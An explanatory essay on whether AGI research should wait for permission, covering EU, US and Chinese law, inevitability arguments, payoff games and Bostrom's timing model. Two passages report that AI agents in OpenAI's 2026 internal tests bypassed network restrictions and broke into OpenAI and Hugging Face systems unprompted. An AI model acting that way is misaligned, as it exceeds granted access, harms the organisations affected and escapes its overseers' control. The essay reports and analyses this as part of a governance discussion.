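# Should researchers wait for permission before pursuing AGI? The arguments over whether scientific progress can be deliberately paced

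## What is being asked: permission from whom, and for what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies are openly trying to build it. Engineers, philosophers and governments now argue publicly about whether these companies and their researchers should first get permission, meaning consent from someone other than the party that wants to do the research. The disagreement is partly ethical, because the risks of AGI would fall on people who have no say in building it. A larger part is probably factual, because people disagree about whether waiting would change when AGI arrives or only who builds it first.

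### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from systems about as good as an unskilled person to systems that outperform everyone, and grades breadth separately from skill. Under the plain definition above, an AGI could do the work of both an accountant and a molecular biologist. A rule requiring permission before building AGI would need a test for AGI, and no test is generally accepted.

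Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it outperforms humans only at chess.

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the work those chips do. Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. European law sets one of its thresholds at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each continuously doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

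Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a laboratory needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and a year later finds a method more than three times as efficient. It can then train an equally capable and no less dangerous model while staying below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then build their own. A model might write the training code for the next model and choose which experiments to run, and the next model would do both jobs better. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reserves the term for systems that create new versions of themselves entirely autonomously. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree and has already begun, since AI companies describe their systems as heavily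 involved in AI research, as Andrš notes.

### Who could give permission

There are at least six candidates, and asking would mean something different for each.

- Peers. A researcher could show a plan, or an unpublished result, to others able to do the same work, and hold back if enough of them object. This is cheap and needs no new institution. But nobody has settled who counts as a peer or how many objections are enough, and showing an idea around also spreads it.
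- An employer, or the employer's board. Researchers at a frontier company (one that trains the most capable models of its time) already need approval to use thousands of chips, but what they ask for is budget. Permission in the stronger sense would require someone in the company who could refuse a training run as too dangerous and make the refusal stick.
- An ethics committee. Universities have these for research on human subjects, and a scientist submits a protocol and waits. Training a model on text usually involves no human subjects, so it rarely comes before one. American federal rules also tell such committees to leave aside the long-range effects of applying what the research finds, which is exactly what worries people about AGI.
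- A regulator. The company would hand its plans and test results to a public authority and wait for a yes, as drug makers do before they sell a new medicine.
- A group of states. Governments would agree on which projects may proceed, and a company would apply through its own government or to a joint agency. Each state would want some way to check that the others were applying the same rule.
- The public. Nobody can put the question to eight billion people. In practice consent would come through legislatures, referendums or citizens' assemblies, nearly all of them national, while the risk is not.

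Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a test for every candidate. People have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the work, not just recommend a halt, while stopping still makes a difference. They must also be held accountable if they fail to do so. The model is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. At most AI laboratories, the paper argues, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This claim rests on judgement rather than a survey. It seems right for training, but it is now too strong for sales in Europe, where regulators can keep a model off the market.

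### What the permission would cover

"Pursuing AGI" is a bundle of activities, and a rule that suits one of them may be useless for another.

One person can publish an idea without special equipment, and nobody can take it back. A rule would have to work before publication, and would mostly rely on the author's own restraint or an employer's review.

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of money and a good deal of planning, so a company knows well ahead that it will happen, and others could know too. This makes it the easiest activity to require permission for.

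Using AI to do AI research has no such moment. It happens daily inside companies, in many small tasks that outsiders do not see. One proposal would require a company to wait before using a new model to develop further models.

Most existing law addresses release, the most visible step, but models can do damage before they are released. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, "the broadest confirmed role" belonged to a research model that the company had kept internal, so a requirement to get permission before release would not have applied to it.

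Restraint also varies in strength. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, for instance by requiring three months of tests between model generations. A pause stops the work temporarily, and a single company can start or end one whenever it chooses. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of research, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It could, for example, prohibit training above some amount of compute until independent evaluators accept the evidence of safety. A permanent ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. A moratorium whose conditions nobody can meet is in effect a permanent ban, and a licensing system can produce any of these outcomes, depending on how often the licensor grants approval.

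### What the law requires before training

As of late 2026, a company needs no licence to train a frontier model in the European Union, the United States or China. It has duties to notify, test and report, most of which apply when it releases the model.

The EU comes closest to regulating the training stage. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and guard the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the legal text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced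 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies can know this before training ends because they allocate their compute in advance. The Commission's guidelines state that notification may fall due during training, according to *EU Commission* (2025) by the law firm Orrick.

A company that notifies the Commission is not asking for permission to train the model, though. It may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk after all. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company still has extra duties for that model, but training continues.

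The Commission can refuse permission later, at the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The definition of adequate testing is still somewhat loose. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission had not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a code of practice instead.

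It is also unclear how far these duties apply to models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition (annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš warns companies not to assume that in-house models fall outside the Act. These rules leave unclear whether the Act covers a model used only to help build the next model, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

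In an executive order of June 2026, the US government asked companies for up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, a request they may decline (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, the clause covers the development of models as well as their release, and the 30 days replaced an earlier plan for 90. The same commentary suggests that participation may become nearly compulsory, since a company that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. Outsiders have had little to check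 this lawyer's forecast against, because the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may consult the government about whether a model still under development qualifies for the framework, which is the closest the American scheme comes to the training stage. On 29 September President Trump announced an accord with company leaders that includes internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Senate negotiators want firmer rules. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes their bill, still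 a draft in September, which would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Those state laws do not require permission either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

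China has something much closer to a licence, but it applies to release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of swaying public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for clearance before they launch. The measures exempt research and development that doesn't provide a service to the public in China, so they don't require companies to wait before training a model.

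### From Joy's essay to 2026

The modern argument goes back to April 2000, when Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread without limit. These technologies also needed no rare materials, and companies were developing them, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. He conceded that such restraint would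 be harder to verify for commercial technologies.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted most of the dangers but rejected broad relinquishment as the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturization across all technology, and that countless separate projects were pursuing it, so there was no single effort to call off. He thought that relinquishing technological advance would be economic suicide for a person, company or nation, and that abandoning whole fields would only push them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He gave no cases of this happening, and the prediction fits work done in a small laboratory better than training runs that need warehouses full of chips. But he did endorse "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building things that can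 replicate in a natural environment, together with oversight by regulators. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of what people could and should give up, and much of the present dispute is still about that. Kurzweil's examples worked because the forbidden thing was narrow enough to name. It is less clear that AGI research has a part like that, though recursive self-improvement is an obvious candidate.

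The same dispute reached AI in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and leaders of rival companies publicly agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues identify a difficulty these leaders share, which is that each company can slow only its own work.

### Five positions and four factual questions

People who have thought about this tend to end up in one of five places:

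- Someone will discover AGI whoever abstains, so waiting for permission changes nothing.
- Research should go ahead without permission, because delay has real costs and nobody who might grant permission knows enough to decide well.
- A person who thinks the work too dangerous should refuse to do it, or should at least defer to the judgement of others before acting alone.
- Companies and governments should slow development to a speed that safety work can match, without stopping it.
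- States should halt development by treaty until agreed conditions are met.

Some of these positions are compatible. Someone could accept the factual claim that AGI is inevitable and still refuse to take part, as one might refuse to join a robbery that will happen anyway. Someone could also want a treaty but settle for pacing.

Where they do conflict, it is mostly over four questions of fact. Would AGI arrive later if one person or company refused to work on it? If not, refusing may keep a conscience clear, but it gives nobody more time. Has anyone deliberately held research back before, and how long did it last? Can rival companies and states hold back together when each would gain by continuing while the others stopped? And which parts of AI progress can anyone slow, given that inspectors can count chips but not ideas?

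## The case that discoveries come whoever abstains

The belief that discoveries will come no matter who abstains is much older than the companies now trying to build AGI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. The technology writer Kevin Kelly repeats some of their cases in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether railways and electric motors had made the electric railway inevitable. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. They also concluded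 that nobody can know an invention in advance, so their theory gives no dates for future ones.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Two years earlier, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person ever made is the kind that needs explaining. The scientist Henry Cavendish provides a test, because he left many findings unpublished and other people later made them again. But rediscovery could take decades. Cavendish had worked out what is now called Ohm's law by about 1781, and Georg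 Ohm published it in 1827.

The general claim is hard to refute. Kelly points out that scientists often drop a line of work when someone else publishes first, so most duplicates never enter the record. That is surely true of some discoveries, but it also lets a believer assume that every discovery made only once was about to be made by someone else.

The best-known version of this argument for AI comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because physical constraints and economic incentives leave little room for anything else. Their AI example is GPT-4. They infer from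 the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough compute to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

### The argument in steps

Put as numbered premises and conclusions, the argument runs like this:

1. A discovery comes within reach when the knowledge and tools it needs exist.
2. Once a valuable discovery is within reach, many parties look for it.
3. If one of them abstains, another succeeds.
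4. So one party's abstention does not change the outcome.
5. So no party has a reason to wait for permission.

"Outcome" is doing a lot of work here. People who accept the argument may come away believing any of these claims, which differ a great deal in strength:

- Someone eventually finds every possible technology worth having.
- The date is fixed, in the sense that a discovery comes when its preconditions are ready and not when a particular genius or company turns up.
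- No decision can move the date, whether one party makes it or all of them make it together.

Eventual discovery is the easiest claim to defend, and it needs only the premises about reach and search. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes a careful version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. The condition most naturally refers to research in general, and on that reading a ban on AGI alone would eventually fail as long as the rest of science continued. The conjecture sets no date, so it would be equally true whether this happened in 2030 or 2400.

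Looser versions of the argument drop the condition. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) explains the continued pursuit of AGI partly by "Gabor's Law", which holds that people end up doing everything that is technologically possible. It adds that if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue. Yet it also denies that forecasts of AGI establish an inevitable path, because politics and regulation shape the path too. These positions are compatible only if "inevitable" means something different in each.

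The claim that a discovery will arrive on a fixed date whoever abstains requires the premise that another party will succeed, and also an unstated premise that this party is close behind. Most of the historical evidence for inevitability concerns the order of discoveries rather than their timing. Kelly took 53 prehistoric innovations that had arisen independently in three regions of the world and, with a statistician's help, compared the sequences. They correlated at 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy, all of which the Aztecs had developed without European help. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, and people in western Asia had been smelting iron for more than 2,500 years. If two civilizations can make much the same discoveries in much the same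 order thousands of years apart, the order does not determine the dates. AI companies share papers, staff and chip suppliers, so the gaps between them are far shorter than thousands of years.

Invention also doesn't always follow quickly once its prerequisites exist. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but, as Grace recounts, nobody made a serious effort to develop it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The value was enormous and the discovery was public, but Merton's other condition, enough people paying attention, wasn't met for eleven years. Ogburn (1923) didn't think the pace was fixed either. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, he compared the growth of invention to compound interest, because a larger stock of inventions produces new ones faster, but he also listed obstacles that could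 hold it back.

Einstein should be the strongest example of an inevitable discovery, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kelly concludes that Einstein, the greatest genius of all, got ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years". He bases this on the biographer Walter Isaacson, who wrote that someone else would have found relativity, but not for *at least* ten years, so Kelly has treated a minimum as a best guess. Even a ten-year delay would be very long in AI.

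None of the premises supports the claim that no decision can move the date of a discovery. The premise that someone else will step in applies when one party drops out and the others carry on, but not if they all stop. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can cause delay, and say only that humans seem unable to give up a transformative technology entirely. The preconditions also depend on decisions. The compute that made GPT-4 possible existed because companies ordered chips and built data centres to hold them.

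### What competition adds

Most people who find this argument convincing believe competition is what makes the discoveries come. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the political scientist Allan Dafoe discussed an old saying against determinism, that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it. He replied that "military economic competition" pushes people through.

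The mechanism resembles natural selection. When a new technology appears, many groups ignore it, but one adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to a fitter rival. This can happen even if nobody wants the result. Japan's rulers deliberately limited foreign technology for two centuries, until American steam warships sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay in 1853. Fifteen years later the old government had fallen, and its successor began industrializing as fast as it could.

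Selection favours a technology only when the advantage goes to the group that adopts it, outweighs the drawbacks for that group, and arrives soon enough to matter. Barnett and colleagues use conditions like these to explain apparent counterexamples to their argument. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job almost as cheaply. They could forgo human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had no substitute, and several states built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

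This argument risks being circular, because one can always say afterwards that a technology people gave up was not that advantageous. But anyone can check in advance whether a technology has no close substitute and brings benefits quickly, and AI does well on both tests. If machines can do almost any task, a country without them probably falls behind quickly.

Still, Dafoe's mechanism is about adoption, and nobody can lose to a rival's AGI before the rival has one. Until then, companies are responding to what they expect. A defender of inevitability could fairly answer that AGI has no clear starting point. Each slightly better model already brings in customers and helps with military work, so competition can push developers forward one model at a time without anyone choosing AGI as such. That seems right, and a single country or company that abstained for long would probably be at a serious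 disadvantage. The argument applies less to a rule that binds all the serious competitors, because none of them would then have AGI to use against the others. Whether they could agree on such a rule and keep it is a separate question.

### Would someone else really step in?

Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI scientists about risk, disputes the premise that someone else will always do the work a researcher declines. Grace observes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", because most possible machines are worthless. Nobody thinks AGI is worthless, but if some kind of AI would leave its own creators much worse off, they have no more reason to build it than a useless machine, and would do so only by mistake. Grace also lists valuable technologies that caution has slowed, from medical research to human genetic engineering, and guesses that economic forces are "feebler than commonly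 thought".

The obvious reply is that people fear a developer will build AGI by misjudging the risk. Developers disagree about the danger, and the one who underrates it most may go ahead. Grace recognizes this and uses some simple games to work out when having a rival is a reason to build.

Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the other versions, if anyone builds, everything may be destroyed, which costs both players 10 units. One player's average payoffs are then:

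| You | Your rival | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building destroys everything half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Pass | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Pass | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Pass | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary arms race, building is better whatever the rival does, so anyone who abstains can expect the other to build. Passing is always better when building is certain to destroy everything. When building has an even chance of destroying everything, each side does best to copy its rival, passing if the rival passes (a payoff of 0 rather than −1) and building if the rival builds (−6 rather than −10).

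With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does until the chance of destruction reaches 45%. Few people in AI put the chance that high. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which is too low to end the arms race in this model. But Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and a loss of 10 units is oddly small for extinction when building alone takes away 1. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead, the threshold drops to about 8%, within the surveyed range. Between that threshold and 90%, each player does best by copying the other.

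The game leaves out a lot. For instance, a second builder adds no extra danger, and neither player can be more careful than the other. But it does show that economics does not guarantee a replacement for a builder who abstains. Whether one appears depends on how dangerous the parties think the technology is, how much they care about that danger, and what they expect each other to do.

### Believing it can help make it true

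When each company's best move is to copy its rival, expectations can determine the result. If each is sure that the other will build, both build, and their expectations come true. The expectation that the other would hold back would have been just as self-fulfilling.

The belief that a race to develop AI was unavoidable helped create OpenAI, one of the strongest competitors in it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in litigation, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. They launched OpenAI that December, and we can't know how AI would have developed without it. Inventors in general seem to assume that someone else will get there if they don't. Kelly writes that every inventor he has known rushes to publish or patent as if someone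 else were about to have the same idea.

The belief also affects people outside the laboratories. Dotson (2015, *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*) studies how everyday experience and habits of thought lead citizens to see technologies as beyond democratic choice. In a British survey that Grace cites, respondents felt they had no control over AI's development, and some gave technological determinism as a reason. Voters who feel that way are unlikely to press their governments for rules, which gives governments less reason to write them.

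Unlike a forecast that a comet will return in 2061, the prediction that AGI is inevitable depends for its accuracy partly on how many people accept it. This does not refute the prediction. Belief did not make alchemy work, and a rival that is really building AGI will not stop because it learns that the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Nor can one sceptical company escape the self-fulfilling effect alone, since its rivals' expectations matter as much as its own.

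### From "it will come" to "don't wait"

Even if AGI will come no matter who abstains, it doesn't follow that nobody should wait for permission. That would follow only if all that mattered were whether AGI eventually arrives.

Delaying a discovery can be useful even if someone will eventually make it. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time would have to go to safety work to make a difference. Governments and public opinion can also change within a year.

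It also matters what kind of AGI arrives, and on this point Kelly's view supports the other side, even though Kelly believes in inevitability. Kelly thinks that only the general concept of an invention is inevitable, and that human choice matters more as the invention gets more specific. The electric light bulb was bound to come, but not in Edison's particular design. During the Second World War, six teams working in isolation found the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four mostly ignored it, two used it in experiments, and one built a bomb. An AGI that obeys its operators and one that doesn't may be the same invention in Kelly's sense, but the difference between them is most of what people are worried about.

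Barnett and colleagues would say that competition also settles many of the specifics. They argue that companies cannot simply choose to build tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, so the robots outcompete the person. This is plausible for full automation, where the cheaper option is also the more complete one. It is less clear that the market would also favor safety. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago reads it as advice to join what you cannot beat, and argues that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom similarly concluded from the completion conjecture that if every important capability is coming, it makes sense to get the protective ones before the dangerous ones.

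Asking permission can differ from abstaining, depending on who grants it. A researcher who waits for the approval of worried colleagues may be replaced, and a company that waits for its own ethics board may lose its lead. But a regulator's refusal can apply to every company in the country, including those that would otherwise have taken over the work. The case for inevitability is therefore strongest against a researcher or company that waits alone, weaker against a national licence, and weakest against an agreement among all the states able to build AGI.

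The argument also undermines people who use it to justify going ahead. If AGI will arrive on the same date without them, so will the medicines and wealth it brings, and they can't claim credit for hastening either. Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the date as movable. They argue that full automation could cure diseases and extend billions of lives, so sooner is better, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But if engineers can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back, and the dispute is then about whether the benefits of delay would outweigh the harms.

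## The case for going ahead without permission

Many opponents of a slowdown agree that governments could hold AGI back, perhaps for years, but think doing so would be a mistake. Their reasons are mostly independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Freedom of inquiry

The oldest reason is that nobody should need permission to find something out. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares scientific research "free of constraint". The usual rationale, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that no authority can reliably tell which ideas the world would be better off without, and suppressing an idea makes it harder to discover that the authority was wrong. The same thinking probably influenced the American rule that ethics committees should not consider the long-range effects of a study's findings.

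In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program because the State Department's rules treated publication as exporting arms. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The kind of encryption officials wanted to control now protects ordinary online payments.

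Freedom of inquiry is a good reason not to license AI papers, but a fairly weak reason not to license large training runs. Mill allowed society to restrain actions that harm other people, and a training run on thousands of chips is more like running a reactor than writing a paper about fission. Physicists accept that reactors need licences. Algorithmic progress is an awkward case because it consists of ideas, which a government could hardly restrict without restricting speech.

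### Learning by trial and error

The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized the term "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that title. Under his rule, people may experiment with new technologies by default, and society deals with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The opposite rule, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show in advance that their product is safe. Thierer argues that policies built around the worst case also prevent the best cases, and that hardly anyone notices the loss because the products never exist. His rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, and people who fear AGI disagree with those who don't about whether that burden has been met.

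The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. Hanson accepted that future AIs might fail in new ways and that people might then want new controls, but saw no point in designing them before anyone knew much about the failures. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes Hanson with approval and lists failed predictions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000. Bailey concludes that people lack the foresight to meet the standard in the 2023 open letter, under which developers should be confident that powerful systems will have good effects before building them.

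The list is weaker evidence than it seems. Any forecast of human extinction on such a list must have failed, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. Even if Russell's odds were right, humanity would have survived one time in four. The famine and wildlife forecasts are better evidence, because people would have been around to see them come true. But going ahead also requires foresight, because people who do so are assuming that whatever goes wrong can be fixed.

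In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the company's approach as releasing weaker systems and learning from them, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". The weak point of this trial and error is its assumption that weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Developers learn little about a more capable successor from a model that behaves well only because it can't yet misbehave.

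Hanson's advice also depended on when he gave it. Failures have since appeared, including the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A defender of trial and error can fairly say that the method worked, because developers discovered a fault while the damage was limited. But by Hanson's own reasoning, people may start to want new controls once such failures appear.

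### The human cost of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument bluntly in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that preventing AI that would have saved people's lives is "a form of murder".

Cotra and Piper set out the case more carefully in *The costs of caution*. They point out that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that good enough medicine could prevent. Tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers work on these problems. AI that could do their jobs might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers, and a cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might come within years. The essay, written in the first person, mentions grandparents in their nineties for whom faster AI may be the best hope of living more than a few more years. It still calls for slower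 development, because nobody could recover from the worst outcome.

How many people would die because of a delay depends on what limits medicine. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. AGI could presumably plan trials and run factories better, but learning a drug's five-year effects on people would still take five years. Many people also die of curable diseases because they don't get treatment. And some of the benefits may not require AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialized system, and a slowdown aimed at general-purpose models could leave such tools alone. It's uncertain how cleanly anyone could separate the two, since general models are useful in the same laboratories.

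Andreessen's moral claim can also be used to argue for waiting. If withholding a possible cure is close to killing, then so is exposing eight billion people to a possible catastrophe without asking them. The choice then depends on the size of the two effects.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), the philosopher behind the technological completion conjecture, tries to compare them. He considers only people who are alive now and asks which launch date would give them the longest expected lives. He likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

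His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Let *p* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − *p*) × (expected years after a success) > (expected years without it).

Bostrom puts the expected remaining years of life without superintelligence at 40, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. For a successful outcome he uses 1,400 years, the average lifespan if medicine kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The condition becomes (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *p* below 97%.

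That figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, still far above the 5–10% that the median machine-learning researcher gave in surveys.

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, though, and waiting could make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore assumes that *p* falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile about 2.5% of people die each year and miss whatever a success would have brought them. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth annually. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points, and costs 2.5% of people an even chance at a very long life. Waiting is clearly better. But each further year removes less risk, and eventually it isn't worth the deaths. Bostrom's formula for the best date is equivalent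 to launching once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ the rate after it (0.0007), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a tenth a year). This gives roughly 19%. A world that starts at 50% gets there in 9.4 years, and a world that starts at 20% gets there in eight months. If safety research halves the risk every year, the threshold drops to about 3%.

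Bostrom then changes the calculation's inputs. The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 50%. Each column after the first adds an assumption to those in the previous column.

| Yearly fall in risk | All life-years count equally | Future years discounted at 3% | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years have diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
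| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. At 3%, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years about 18. The highest risk of death at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%, so someone who discounts at this rate should refuse a 50% risk. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, which suggests that extra years have diminishing value. This makes people more cautious about launching, while the prospect of a better life afterward makes them less so.

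The recommended delay depends more on how fast the risk falls than on which values are used. If safety research halves the risk every year, the recommended delay is three to four years under every set of values. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the recommendation ranges from launching now to waiting 29 years, depending on the values. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls. Time alone doesn't reduce it, so a delay spent on safety research is worth much more than one spent on court cases about the delay.

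### When to wait, and what could go wrong

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research change. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly, so he assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best plan is to deploy it 1.3 years after it becomes available. If people could also bring AGI forward, Bostrom finds that they usually should, to reach the productive testing period sooner, and he describes the combined strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

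This depends heavily on a company being able to keep a dangerous system in the laboratory and study it safely for a year. Bostrom's model puts the AI catastrophe at the moment of launch. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI happened earlier, during internal training and tests.

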